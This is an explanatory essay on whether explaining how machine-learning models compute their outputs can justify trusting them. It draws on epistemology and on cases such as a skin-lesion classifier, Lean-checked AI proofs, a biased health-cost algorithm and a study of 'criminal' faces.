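# Whether Explaining How a Machine-Learning Model Works Can Justify Trusting Its Outputs

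## What it means to explain a model and to trust its outputs

Machine-learning models sort medical images, score loan applications and answer questions in fields where most of their users could not check the answer. Many of these models work in ways that nobody can follow step by step. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make them understandable. A common argument for it is that people can trust a model once they know how it reached its output. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is true.

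Suppose a dermatologist examines a mole on a patient's back and thinks it harmless, but the clinic's software, a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into cancer and not cancer, classifies it as cancer. She hesitates to overrule the model because it is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience. The patient cannot judge the photograph himself, so he has to decide whether to have the mole removed based on her opinion and the model's output. Ferrario and Loi (2022) discuss a similar case in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. An explanation would be useful here if it gave the dermatologist or the patient a better reason to believe or doubt the model's output.

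### Trained models and opacity

A programmer writing a program by hand might specify that any lesion wider than six millimetres with an irregular border counts as suspicious, and anyone who reads the code can find that rule. Nobody writes such rules for a trained model. Its developers choose a general design, usually a network of simple units with adjustable numbers (parameters) on the links between them. A training procedure then runs labelled photographs through the network in small batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the labels. According to Søgaard's *On the opacity of deep neural networks* (2024), spam filters and other older models had hundreds or thousands of parameters, while current language and vision models have millions or billions. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that even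 someone with the whole training set and every parameter could not use them to understand a particular decision.

Philosophers call this condition opacity. The usual definition, from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, is relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone at time t if she "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements", meaning those that bear on whether the result is right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, read those elements as the steps of a justification. To know them, a person must have access to each step and be able to survey them, that is, check them all in a finite time. Someone who understands processors can do this for a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can do it for a deep neural network. Durán and Pozzi (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that no person or team could stop one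 mid-run and describe its full state, let alone predict its next step.

Because opacity is relative to a person, a fairly simple model can be opaque to a patient and clear to the engineer who built it. Opacity also depends on time, since an engineer given a month may learn things she did not know when the output appeared. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on an academic group blog, stresses that neither users nor engineers can currently follow the steps to a language model's output in real time. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements a person could never know, given the kind of creature she is.

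Under Humphreys's definition, a model is opaque to anyone who does not know all of the relevant steps, even if they are missing only one. Most explanations of large models leave out nearly every step, so the models remain opaque in this sense. If these explanations help to justify trust, they must do so by giving partial information.

### Kinds of explanation

In older, logic-based AI, as Páez notes, an explanation was a reason for adding some input to a database. In machine learning the thing to explain is an output, or the workings of the model behind it. A process explanation is an account of how a model computed an output, and people offer several rather different things under that name:

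- An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly, so it needs no separate explanation. A short list of rules might send a patient for a biopsy if the mole is asymmetric and has grown in the past year. Size matters, though: Ferrario and Loi doubt that a decision tree with a thousand nodes is any easier to follow than other models.
- A feature attribution scores parts of the input by how far they pushed the output one way or the other. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, to borrow an example from Durán and Pozzi, the method LIME can flag "sneeze" and "headache" as counting for the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it.
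- A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. A bank's software turns down an applicant, and the explanation is that it would have approved her with another 5,000 euros of income.
- An account of internal mechanisms describes what the parts inside the model do. Researchers might find a group of units that becomes active when a mole has a ragged border, then switch the group off and see whether the model still outputs "cancer".
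- A language model's stated reasoning is the text it generates about how it got to its answer. A patient types in a description of his mole, and the chatbot produces four steps that end in advice to see a doctor. The steps are themselves output, and they need not match the computation that produced the advice.

Attributions and counterfactuals are post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact for a model that nobody can follow directly. The dermatologist in Ferrario and Loi's case asks for an attribution. The software highlights the pixels that contributed most to the output, and they are far from the lesion. From what she knows about skin disease, she thinks it very unlikely that those patches are related to the nature of the mole, so she follows her own judgment. The patient could also see that the highlighted pixels are far from the lesion, but he would not know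 whether the skin around a mole can matter.

Explanations also differ in how much of the system they cover. Durán and Pozzi report a distinction by the philosopher Kathleen Creel between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how it ran on one occasion. The dermatologist wants to know the third, which a manufacturer's manual may leave out even if it covers the first. In *Should AI Models Be Explainable?*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the researcher Shah observes that engineers need to know how a model works to debug it, whereas clinicians may want to know the causes of the patient's condition. Giving people the wrong kind of explanation can make them lose trust in an accurate model.

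### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do what one needs. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, takes this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Reliance in this sense involves so little that people can rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and the tide. It does not even require belief. If the dermatologist books the operation because of the model's output, she relies on the model, whatever she thinks of it.

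Trust is an attitude toward a person or thing, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing. Either can easily exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, although she was not trustworthy. Prejudice can also make people refuse to trust someone who deserves it. So an explanation might make people trust a model more without settling whether they should.

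What trust adds to reliance is disputed. Ferrario and Loi hold that to trust a model is to rely on it while checking it little or not at all. In the fullest form of trust, the dermatologist believes that the model is trustworthy and therefore checks it less. Ferrario and Loi want that belief to be justified and to be caused by the model's actual trustworthiness. A physician who has used a model many times, learned its error patterns and talked to its engineers can meet this standard. A more careful colleague may share her belief but keep checking. An enthusiast who stops checking because the interface is pleasant to use has trust without justification. It is reasonable for a newcomer who has never used the tool to have neither the belief nor the trust.

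This account challenges the slogan that explanations build trust. A dermatologist who studies highlighted pixels to decide whether to accept an output is monitoring the model and so, by this definition, trusts it less. Ferrario and Loi accept this result. They argue that an explanation can support the patient's trust in the doctor and model as a pair, because a doctor who catches some of the model's errors makes the pair more reliable. But monitoring is an imperfect measure of trust. A hospital may order its doctors to check every output, and Ferrario allows in his later paper that doctors under such orders can come to trust the model more as they grow more confident in it.

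Other philosophers think this leaves out the most important part of trust. Annette Baier described trust as reliance on another's good will, and people's reactions to failure seem to support her, since a patient feels betrayed by a doctor who lied to him but not by a light bulb that burns out. A model has no good will, so on this view people can rely on it but never trust it. Ferrario lists several writers who draw that conclusion, but he doubts that an account based on relations between people should settle the matter for software. The account has difficulties even among people, since Richard Holton's confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Whether or not "trust" is the right word, a person who acts on a model's output needs grounds for expecting it to be correct, and good will would not provide them, since even a kind doctor can misread a mole.

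### Believing an output and acting on it

Even if the dermatologist has good reason to believe the mole is cancerous, she may not be justified in cutting it out, because the patient may be ninety and frail, or may refuse. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, hold that justified knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a physician's action, and that physicians must also deliberate about what is desirable. Páez makes this deliberation part of trust itself, which he thinks involves deciding to accept an output and act on it. On his view, two people with the same information can reasonably differ over whether to trust an output because they have different goals or a different tolerance for risk.

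The dermatologist may be right to act on the model's output without believing it. Doctors remove moles that they think are probably harmless, because missing a melanoma is far worse than leaving a small scar. She does need good reason to believe that the chance of cancer is high enough to warrant the operation, and an explanation could change her estimate of that chance without establishing whether the mole is cancerous.

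### Must the believer have access to her reasons?

Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on the believer's mental life, or on what she can find by reflection. On this view, two people who are mentally alike are justified in believing the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* recounts a well-known argument for internalism from Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expects readers to agree that this belief is not justified. A doctor who obeyed a flawless model while knowing nothing about it would be in much the same position. Internalists also imagine someone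 whom a demon deceives about the whole world around her. Her ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, yet she seems as justified as anyone else.

Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts outside the believer's perspective. The best-known version is reliabilism, which says a belief is justified if it was produced by a process that mostly yields true beliefs. One of the externalists' better arguments concerns memory. Sally once read in a reputable source that broccoli is healthy, but she has forgotten where. If she had read it in a disreputable source and forgotten that, she would feel the same today. If she is justified only in the first case, the difference lies in a past she can no longer recall. Internalists may reply that the apparent memory is itself evidence, but then they must accept that a badly formed belief can become better justified when its holder forgets where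 she got it. Externalists disagree about Norman. Some defend his belief, while others require something internal in addition to reliability. The second group still counts as externalist, because externalists deny only that justification is entirely internal.

Both internalists and externalists can appeal to a model's track record, so their dispute is not one between explanations and track records. A dermatologist who has read the model's test results herself possesses a reason to trust its outputs, even though she hasn't learned how the model works. Ferrario and Loi observe that an internalist can accept such a reason, and that externalists differ in being willing to accept mere, untested reliability. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, uses "internalist" and "externalist" in another sense, to mean internal or external to the algorithm. His own position, computational reliabilism, is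 externalist in this sense because it relies on testing, expert practice and other evidence from outside the algorithm.

### A strong claim and a weak one

In its strong form, the claim that explanation justifies trust is that an explanation is sufficient for justified trust, necessary for it, or both. Taken literally, sufficiency fails in the dermatologist's case, because the highlighted pixels helped explain the output and gave her a reason to reject it. Defenders of sufficiency must mean an explanation according to which the model responded to features relevant to the answer. It is harder to say whether even that would be enough.

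Researchers disagree about whether trust in AI requires explainability. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, grants that some kinds of trust may require it, but argues that the kinds appropriate for AI do not. Ning Fan takes the opposite side in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows, provided the trust has a sound inductive basis. In the Stanford HAI article's example of such a basis, an algorithm predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours, and the doctor needs to know only that nine of its last ten such predictions were right.

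The weak form is that an explanation adds some justification to whatever a person already has. Someone can hold this while denying that explanations are either necessary or sufficient for justified trust. It is harder to refute than the stronger forms but establishes less, because the added justification might be too small to affect any decision or might be available only to people with the expertise to use it. Ferrario and Loi resist even the weak form where the object of trust is the model alone. They argue that explanations may help engineers find and repair faults, but that the repaired model's tested reliability is what then justifies relying on it. That argument concerns the model's performance over many cases. The highlighted pixels gave the dermatologist information about which outputs were mistaken, which a high average in testing could not provide.

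## Reasons for an output and reasons for trusting how it was produced

If the patient has his mole removed, a pathologist can examine the tissue and find out whether it is cancer. Her report would confirm or refute the software's output, just as it would a diagnosis made by tossing a coin. The clinic may also have a study in which the software classified 95 of 100 lesions correctly. That study gives some support to every output of the software, but it contains no information about this mole.

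The pathologist's report is an output justification, a reason to think a particular output is correct, whatever produced it. The study is a process justification, a reason to think the process behind an output tends to give correct outputs. A person can have one kind of justification without the other, because good processes sometimes give wrong outputs and bad ones sometimes give right outputs. The table compares two models, one that passed thorough tests and one whose developers used photographs with many wrong labels.

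| | Good process (thorough tests) | Bad process (wrong labels) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | The model classifies a melanoma as cancer. | The model classifies a melanoma as cancer, but only by luck. |
| **Wrong output** | The model classifies a harmless mole as cancer, one of its 5 errors in 100. | The model classifies a harmless mole as cancer, as it often does. |

An output justification helps the dermatologist tell which row she is in, and a process justification helps her tell which column. Evidence about the process is also evidence about the output. If the software is right 95 times in 100 on patients like hers, and she knows nothing else about the mole, she should be about 95% confident in the output. Evidence about the mole can then raise or lower that figure. A single correct output is much weaker evidence about the process, since even tossing a coin gives the right answer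 to half of all yes-or-no questions. But if pathologists confirm a hundred outputs in a row, those hundred output justifications together form a track record, which is a process justification.

A process explanation is not, on its own, a reason of either kind. If the dermatologist learns that the model responded to a ragged border, she knows what happened, but this gives her a reason to believe the output only when combined with something she knows about skin disease, such as that melanomas often have ragged borders.

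### What "process" refers to

People use "process" to mean several things. It may mean the computation that turned the photograph into an output. It may mean the way developers built and tested the model, including what data they trained it on and what they chose for it to predict. Or it may mean the clinic's whole procedure for deciding what to do, of which the model is one step.

A process can be good in one of these senses and bad in another. Developers may test a model thoroughly even though nobody can follow its computation. The same model may then be used in a clinic with a faulty camera, where tired doctors approve whatever it outputs. A mediocre model may do little harm if a pathologist examines a tissue sample before anyone plans major surgery. The kinds of explanation described earlier are about the computation, so a patient learns little from them about how well the developers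 tested the model or how the clinic uses it.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the clearest cases of people justifying an output while knowing almost nothing about how it was produced. In 2026, AI models wrote many proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe how a small program that users trust, called the kernel, checks proofs that they have no reason to trust. The kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

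Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs a separate project to formalize the theorem in Lean, reports on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and it passed the check. The code has over 13.4 million lines, far more than he could have read, and he did not need to know how Claude had arrived at any of them. The check barely changed his confidence in the theorem, though, because he was already 99.9% sure that the existing proof was sound.

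Checking matters more when nobody knows the answer beforehand. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model, many of them on open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the company released its prompts for only the same ten. For nearly all of the results, outsiders know very little about how the model found them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Three papers are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if Lean's checker catches such mistakes.

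Lean checks the proof of the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this is the statement she is interested in. Xena gives the example of a natural-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of 3 or more. This version is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but it will accept a proof of a true statement that is weaker than the one in the accompanying paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, comes with a Lean proof of one of its corollaries.

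The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by OpenAI's model in December 2026 shows the same division within a single result. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six papers also conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers have to rely on the papers for that claim.

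The checker is also a process that can have faults. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that could let a false proof through. So a reader's justification for believing the theorem depends partly on a process justification for Lean, just as a patient who accepts a pathologist's report relies on the pathologist's laboratory. But the reader no longer needs a process justification for Claude. Mathematicians have always had to rely on work they did not check, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". With Lean, they can rely on one small program instead of on the author of each proof.

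### Opaque models as a source of ideas

Scientists can also benefit from an opaque model without treating its outputs as findings. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, draws on the distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they defend them. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and the dream does not count against the idea, because she will not cite it as evidence. Duede argues that opacity does not weaken the justification for a finding if scientists use the model only for discovery.

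One of his cases is about mathematical knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected to its algebraic ones, but the idea was too vague to prove. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so there was probably some connection. They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's accuracy, and three stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that it was closely related to the signature. They found knots that violated their first version, revised it, and proved, without reference to the network, a theorem that limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature.

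One could object that measuring the effect of each input is already a way of explaining the network. Duede replies that the mathematicians could have found the same three inputs by trying out combinations, and that the proof does not depend on this step. He is right about the proof. The explanation contributed nothing to justifying the theorem, but it did help the mathematicians find it by saving them work.

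His other case is about predicting where earthquake aftershocks will occur. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Scientists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, all related to stress in the rock, that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. In Duede's view, the revised theory is justified without the network because it fits physical first principles and predicts better than the old theory. The theory is less clearly separate from the network than in the knot case, since the scientists picked these quantities because they matched the network's predictions. The theory has to be tested on actual aftershocks, and its agreement with the network cannot count as part of that test.

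Duede thinks opacity is a real problem when people treat the output itself as the finding, as a clinic does with a diagnosis. He holds that in most such cases validating the output requires access to the network's logic, and that success on test data usually falls short of what a scientific discipline demands. Reliabilists dispute this. The machine-checked proofs are an exception. Each proof is itself a finding, but the model's opacity does not weaken it because anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof.

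### Motivating and normative reasons

Most outputs cannot be checked with a proof checker, and a biopsy is not always possible, so often the best a person can get is an argument that the output is correct. Some philosophers think people should ask for such arguments instead of explanations of the computation. They call a decision justifiable if someone can give good reasons for it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) base their case on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone.

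In their example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This is his motivating reason, which explains why he donated. But his own doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance he had better reason not to donate.

Babic and colleagues compare their proposal to how American appeal courts work. An appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion. She does not try to find out whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, was really just favouring the police. If the stated reasons are sound, his motives usually do not matter. Babic and colleagues want people to judge a model's decisions in the same way, and they conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

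Babic and colleagues are thinking mainly of decisions. Tom needs a kidney and wants to know why a model has placed him low in the queue. An attribution method would give him a list of weights from a simpler stand-in model. According to Babic and colleagues, the list would not tell him what really put him there or show that the placing was right. To show that it was right, someone would have to discuss how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and which factors should never count. Whether his place is correct is partly a moral question, so an output justification for it has to include values as well as evidence. For a diagnosis like that of the mole, evidence is enough, because the only question is whether the tissue is cancer.

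Babic and colleagues argue that understanding is not sufficient for trust. They imagine a simple, public rule for allocating organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly, but gives anyone who drives a red sports car a 10% lower chance of a fair allocation. People who read the rule would understand it completely and trust it less. They also argue that understanding is not necessary for trust, since people trust paracetamol although nobody fully knows how it works. But the organ example also suggests a use for transparency, because people could discover the penalty just by reading the rule. If the same penalty were hidden in a neural network, most patients would never find out.

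The comparison with courts has an exception too. Babic and colleagues grant in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, even though a bribe is a motivating reason. One explanation is that a bribed judge would write a plausible opinion whichever side had paid him. His stated reasons would then be poor evidence that the decision was right, unless the judge on appeal could check them herself.

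Motivating reasons also help people predict what someone will do next. A person who knows why John gave blood would expect him to donate again whenever he fears that he is infected, which is when his blood could infect others. A model has no motives, but facts about what determines its outputs, whether in its computation or its training, can bear on how it will handle the next case. So normative reasons are mainly relevant to output justification, while what drives the outputs is relevant to process justification. Someone deciding about one kidney may need only the normative reasons, but a hospital about to buy the software also needs some form of process justification.

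### A proxy for medical need

An account of how a model computes its output can be far from a justification for that output. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for extra help. It predicts how much each patient's care will cost and uses that as a proxy for how ill the patient is. But less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care, so at the same score they were considerably sicker than White patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

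*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. There is some evidence that it holds more widely. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic conditions. That version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

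Defenders of justifiability use this case against transparency. Suppose a hospital had a perfect account of how the algorithm calculated each patient's expected cost. The hospital would know which proxy the algorithm used, but not whether cost was a good proxy for need. That depends on facts about patients and hospitals, which are not in the computation. The account also wouldn't show whether extra help should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most.

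This is convincing about the computation. But the fault came from the developers' choice of what the algorithm should predict, which is part of the process if "process" includes how they built it. The researchers found the disparity by comparing scores with signs of actual illness, and they could explain it because they knew that the algorithm predicted costs. The manufacturer also learned from this what to change. Information about how developers built a model can therefore be valuable even where a step-by-step account of its computation would add little.

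### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2020), like Ferrario and Loi, are interested in trust caused by a model's trustworthiness, which they call warranted. This trust is intrinsic if it comes from the model's reasoning and extrinsic if it comes from the model's behaviour under evaluation. A user gains intrinsic trust if she understands how the model reasons and this matches her prior beliefs about how it ought to reason. They compare intrinsic trust to trusting a doctor because she cites respectable studies, and extrinsic trust to trusting her because she has a long history of correct diagnoses.

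Both kinds of trust rest on process justification, since both are about whether the model can be expected to do well. They differ in whether the evidence comes from inside or outside the model. The example of the doctor who cites studies is ambiguous. The studies may show how she reasons, which would be a ground for intrinsic trust. They also support her claim directly, and would even if she had made up her mind first and looked for studies afterwards. In that case the patient would have an output justification but would have learned little about how she reaches her diagnoses.

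An explanation gives a user intrinsic trust only if she has relevant prior beliefs. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson who has no idea how an expert should approach the problem will gain no intrinsic trust from following it. She may still know something useful, such as that the number of commas in a text should not affect the answer.

*Whether to trust* (Frame, Coulthard and colleagues, 2024) argues that even experts cannot have intrinsic trust in a model that outperforms them. The paper's reason is that such a model must have found relationships the experts did not know about, so its reasoning will never match their beliefs and they have to rely on outside evidence. This is true of some models but probably not of all. A model might look for the same signs as a team of radiologists and outperform them because it never gets tired,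 in which case its reasoning would match theirs.

Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues require that the test cases have accurate labels and resemble the cases in which people will use the model, that conditions do not change much over time, and that the score measures how well the model does what people are trusting it to do. An algorithm like the one Obermeyer's team studied could pass a test of how well it predicts costs. Passing would justify trusting it to forecast spending, but not to find the sickest patients.

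### Arguments for right and wrong outputs

Some defenders of justifiability also want to automate the arguments for a model's outputs. A second model would write an argument for the first model's output, but the argument would not need to describe how the first model produced it. Babic and colleagues are sceptical because they think facts in training data cannot settle which moral principles to adopt.

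There is also an objection from reliability. Suppose that model A is right 99% of the time and gives no arguments, while model B is right 80% of the time and gives an argument for each output. When they disagree, it seems that one should believe A and that B's arguments make no difference. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the models' errors are independent, A is right in about 96% of their disagreements.

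The reply is that 96% is an average over all disagreements, while B's argument is about this one. If B's argument contains a decisive reason why A is wrong here, the person should side with B. Track records can also leave a person stuck when her own judgment conflicts with a model's. Imagine a doctor who favours chemotherapy for a dying man while a more reliable model recommends palliative care. She goes over her reasoning and finds no mistake. An argument could remind her that the man most values eating with his family and that chemotherapy would take this away. She knew about his background but had overlooked how much it mattered, and the model's accuracy figure could not have shown her that.

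But a fluent system can produce an argument for any output, including a wrong one. If the argument is a proof, a wrong answer means it contains a mistake, which a careful reader can find. An argument from incomplete evidence, however, can have a false conclusion even when every premise is true, as when a mole has all the usual signs of melanoma and turns out to be harmless. A sound argument may be a good reason whether or not people can tell it from a bad one, but a reader who cannot tell them apart gains no justification from being convinced.

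The value of an argument therefore depends on how often such arguments convince the reader when the output is right and how often they convince her when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its arguments convince her 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Out of 100 outputs, she is convinced by the arguments for 72 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. So when an argument convinces her, the chance that the output is right is 72 out of 84, or about 86%. When an argument doesn't convince her, the chance is 8 out of 16, so her confidence should fall to 50%. If the arguments convinced her equally often whether the output was right or wrong, her confidence should stay at 80%.

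In this example the arguments are mainly useful for choosing what to check. If she can send 16 of the 100 cases for a biopsy and picks those whose arguments didn't convince her, she will catch 8 of the 20 errors. Picking 16 at random would catch about 3. If she has no way to check, the arguments do not help her get more answers right, because rejecting the unconvincing outputs would lose as many right answers as it gained. The figures depend on the reader. A dermatologist may recognize most bad arguments about moles, while her patient may find good and bad ones equally convincing.

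The same arithmetic applies to models A and B. When they disagree, B has about a 4% chance of being right before the reader sees its argument. If B's arguments convince at the rates just given, a convincing argument raises that chance only to about 6%. For B to be as likely to be right as A, its arguments would have to convince the reader about 25 times as often when B is right as when it is wrong. A proof checked by Lean can meet that standard, because Lean's kernel very rarely accepts a proof of something false.

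## Whether knowing the mechanism shows that the output is right

Arguments for transparency often infer that an output is correct from how the model computed it. That inference also requires knowledge of the subject. For example, learning that software relied on a lesion's ragged border gives a dermatologist reason to believe its diagnosis only if she already knows how ragged borders relate to skin disease.

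### The argument from transparency

Durán defines this view in order to argue against it. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output just in case someone has shown her, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm arrived at it, and she has reason to believe that the path is as shown. Applied to the mole, the argument runs:

1. Someone has shown the dermatologist the path by which the software arrived at "cancer".
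2. She has good reason to believe that the software followed this path.
3. Therefore, she is justified in believing that the mole is cancer.

Premise 2 is hard to establish, because explanations can misdescribe a model. But even if she can establish it, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the software classified every mole photographed on a Tuesday as cancer. An engineer could prove to her that the software had followed this rule, and she would still have no reason to think that the mole was cancer.

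The argument also needs the premise that the dermatologist has good reason to believe that paths of this kind tend to lead to correct outputs. This is a process justification. It does not follow from premises 1 and 2, which only describe what the software did. Testing could provide it, if software that follows this path has been right in thousands of past cases, but then the dermatologist could have relied on the test results without seeing the path. Knowledge of the subject, such as what melanomas look like, could also provide it, as could a mathematical proof that a rule gives the right answers.

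Durán's main illustration of transparency relies on knowledge of the subject. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers, suggested that the arthritis drug baricitinib might help against COVID-19. A graph shows that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein linked to the virus's entry into cells, and that it also binds to a second protein, GAK, and this binding makes certain viruses less infectious. Several rival drugs inhibit only AAK1 of the two. A pharmacologist who reads the graph has good reason to take the suggestion seriously. But the graph consists of claims about drugs and proteins, and it would support baricitinib just as well if a student had drawn it from the same research. So the graph is an output justification as well as a process explanation.

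Durán also mentions the philosopher Carlos Zednik's broader notion of transparency, which includes knowledge of the patterns in the world that the algorithm tracks. Someone with this knowledge may well have the missing premise, but some of her reasons then come from outside the algorithm.

### The study of criminal faces

Durán's test case is a notorious 2016 study. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang tested whether a model could tell criminals from other people by their faces. They collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair or scars. The 1,126 photographs of non-criminals came from the internet. Of the 730 photographs in the criminal set, 330 showed wanted suspects whose pictures the police had published, and a city police department supplied the rest.

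Wu and Zhang cropped the photographs to the face and upper neck, evened out the lighting and trained four kinds of model. The best was a neural network, which classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for 61%. Durán gives the network's accuracy as about 95%, but that figure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen criminal's face as more criminal than a randomly chosen non-criminal's.

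Wu and Zhang retrained the models on the same faces with random labels to check that the models were not just memorizing photographs. Average accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as chance. They concluded that only a real difference between the two sets of faces could explain the original result.

Wu and Zhang then looked for the features responsible. They used a separate method to find the regions of the face that best distinguished the two sets, and took measurements there. In the criminal set, the upper lip was on average 23% more curved, the inner corners of the eyes were 6% closer together, and the angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 20% smaller. These are facts about the photographs, and nobody showed that the neural network used them. But if it did, a police officer could trace the output "criminal" to a man's lips, eyes and mouth, and under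 the argument from transparency, the officer would be entitled to believe it.

A more ordinary explanation for the results is that the two groups' photographs were taken for different purposes. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) wrote that the criminals' photographs were government-issued ID portraits, while organizations such as law firms and real estate companies had taken most of the non-criminals' photographs for their websites, where people pose differently. Wu and Zhang denied that the non-criminals were smiling, but reported that their Chinese students and colleagues found those faces somewhat more relaxed. A slight smile widens the mouth, which would by itself increase the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth. Wu and Zhang also had no information about the men's social class, and guessed that the models would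 do worse if they could control for it. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) likewise attributes the high accuracies in this line of research to poorly designed experiments, in which irrelevant differences between photographs coincide with the criminal label.

The test with random labels cannot rule this out. Shuffling the labels breaks any connection between a man's face and his criminal record, but also between the label and where the photograph came from, so a network that had learned to recognize website portraits would have failed the test in the same way.

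Even if the accuracy were real, it would not justify believing a particular output. Wu and Zhang made this point when they tried to reassure their critics. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, and their network flagged 89% of criminals and 7% of non-criminals. Among 10,000 men, it would flag about 32 of the 36 criminals and about 697 of the 9,964 others, so a flagged man would have only about a 4% chance of being a criminal. The officer could know every step of the computation without knowing that chance, because it depends on how common crime is.

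### Whether the justification is circular

Durán thinks transparency fails to justify trusting the outputs because the justification is circular. Wu and Zhang can identify the functions that account for the network's high accuracy, but those same functions computed the outputs, so citing them cannot justify believing the outputs. He thinks the functions show at most that the network is robust, and only in a limited way.

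Justifying an output by the steps that produced it is not always circular. If a shopkeeper doubts a total, it is reasonable to go through the addition with her, because she has independent reason to believe that addition, done properly, gives the right total. The officer has no such reason to believe that curved lips indicate crime. The main problem with the explanation he is given is that it lacks this premise, and it becomes circular only when someone tries to get the premise from the model itself. Suppose the officer asks why he should believe that lip curvature is a sign of criminality, and is told that an accurate model relies on it. He then asks why he should trust the model on new faces, and is told that it relies on a sign of criminality. Both answers depend on the same 1,856 photographs, and if those are misleading, the explanation is misleading too.

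Durán grants in a note that a defender of explainable AI could reply by comparing the features in the explanation with what experts know about the domain. If the model responds to features that experts have independent reason to consider relevant, the defender has some reason to believe the output, and if it ignores them, some reason to doubt it. This reasoning isn't circular, because the experts' knowledge did not come from the model.

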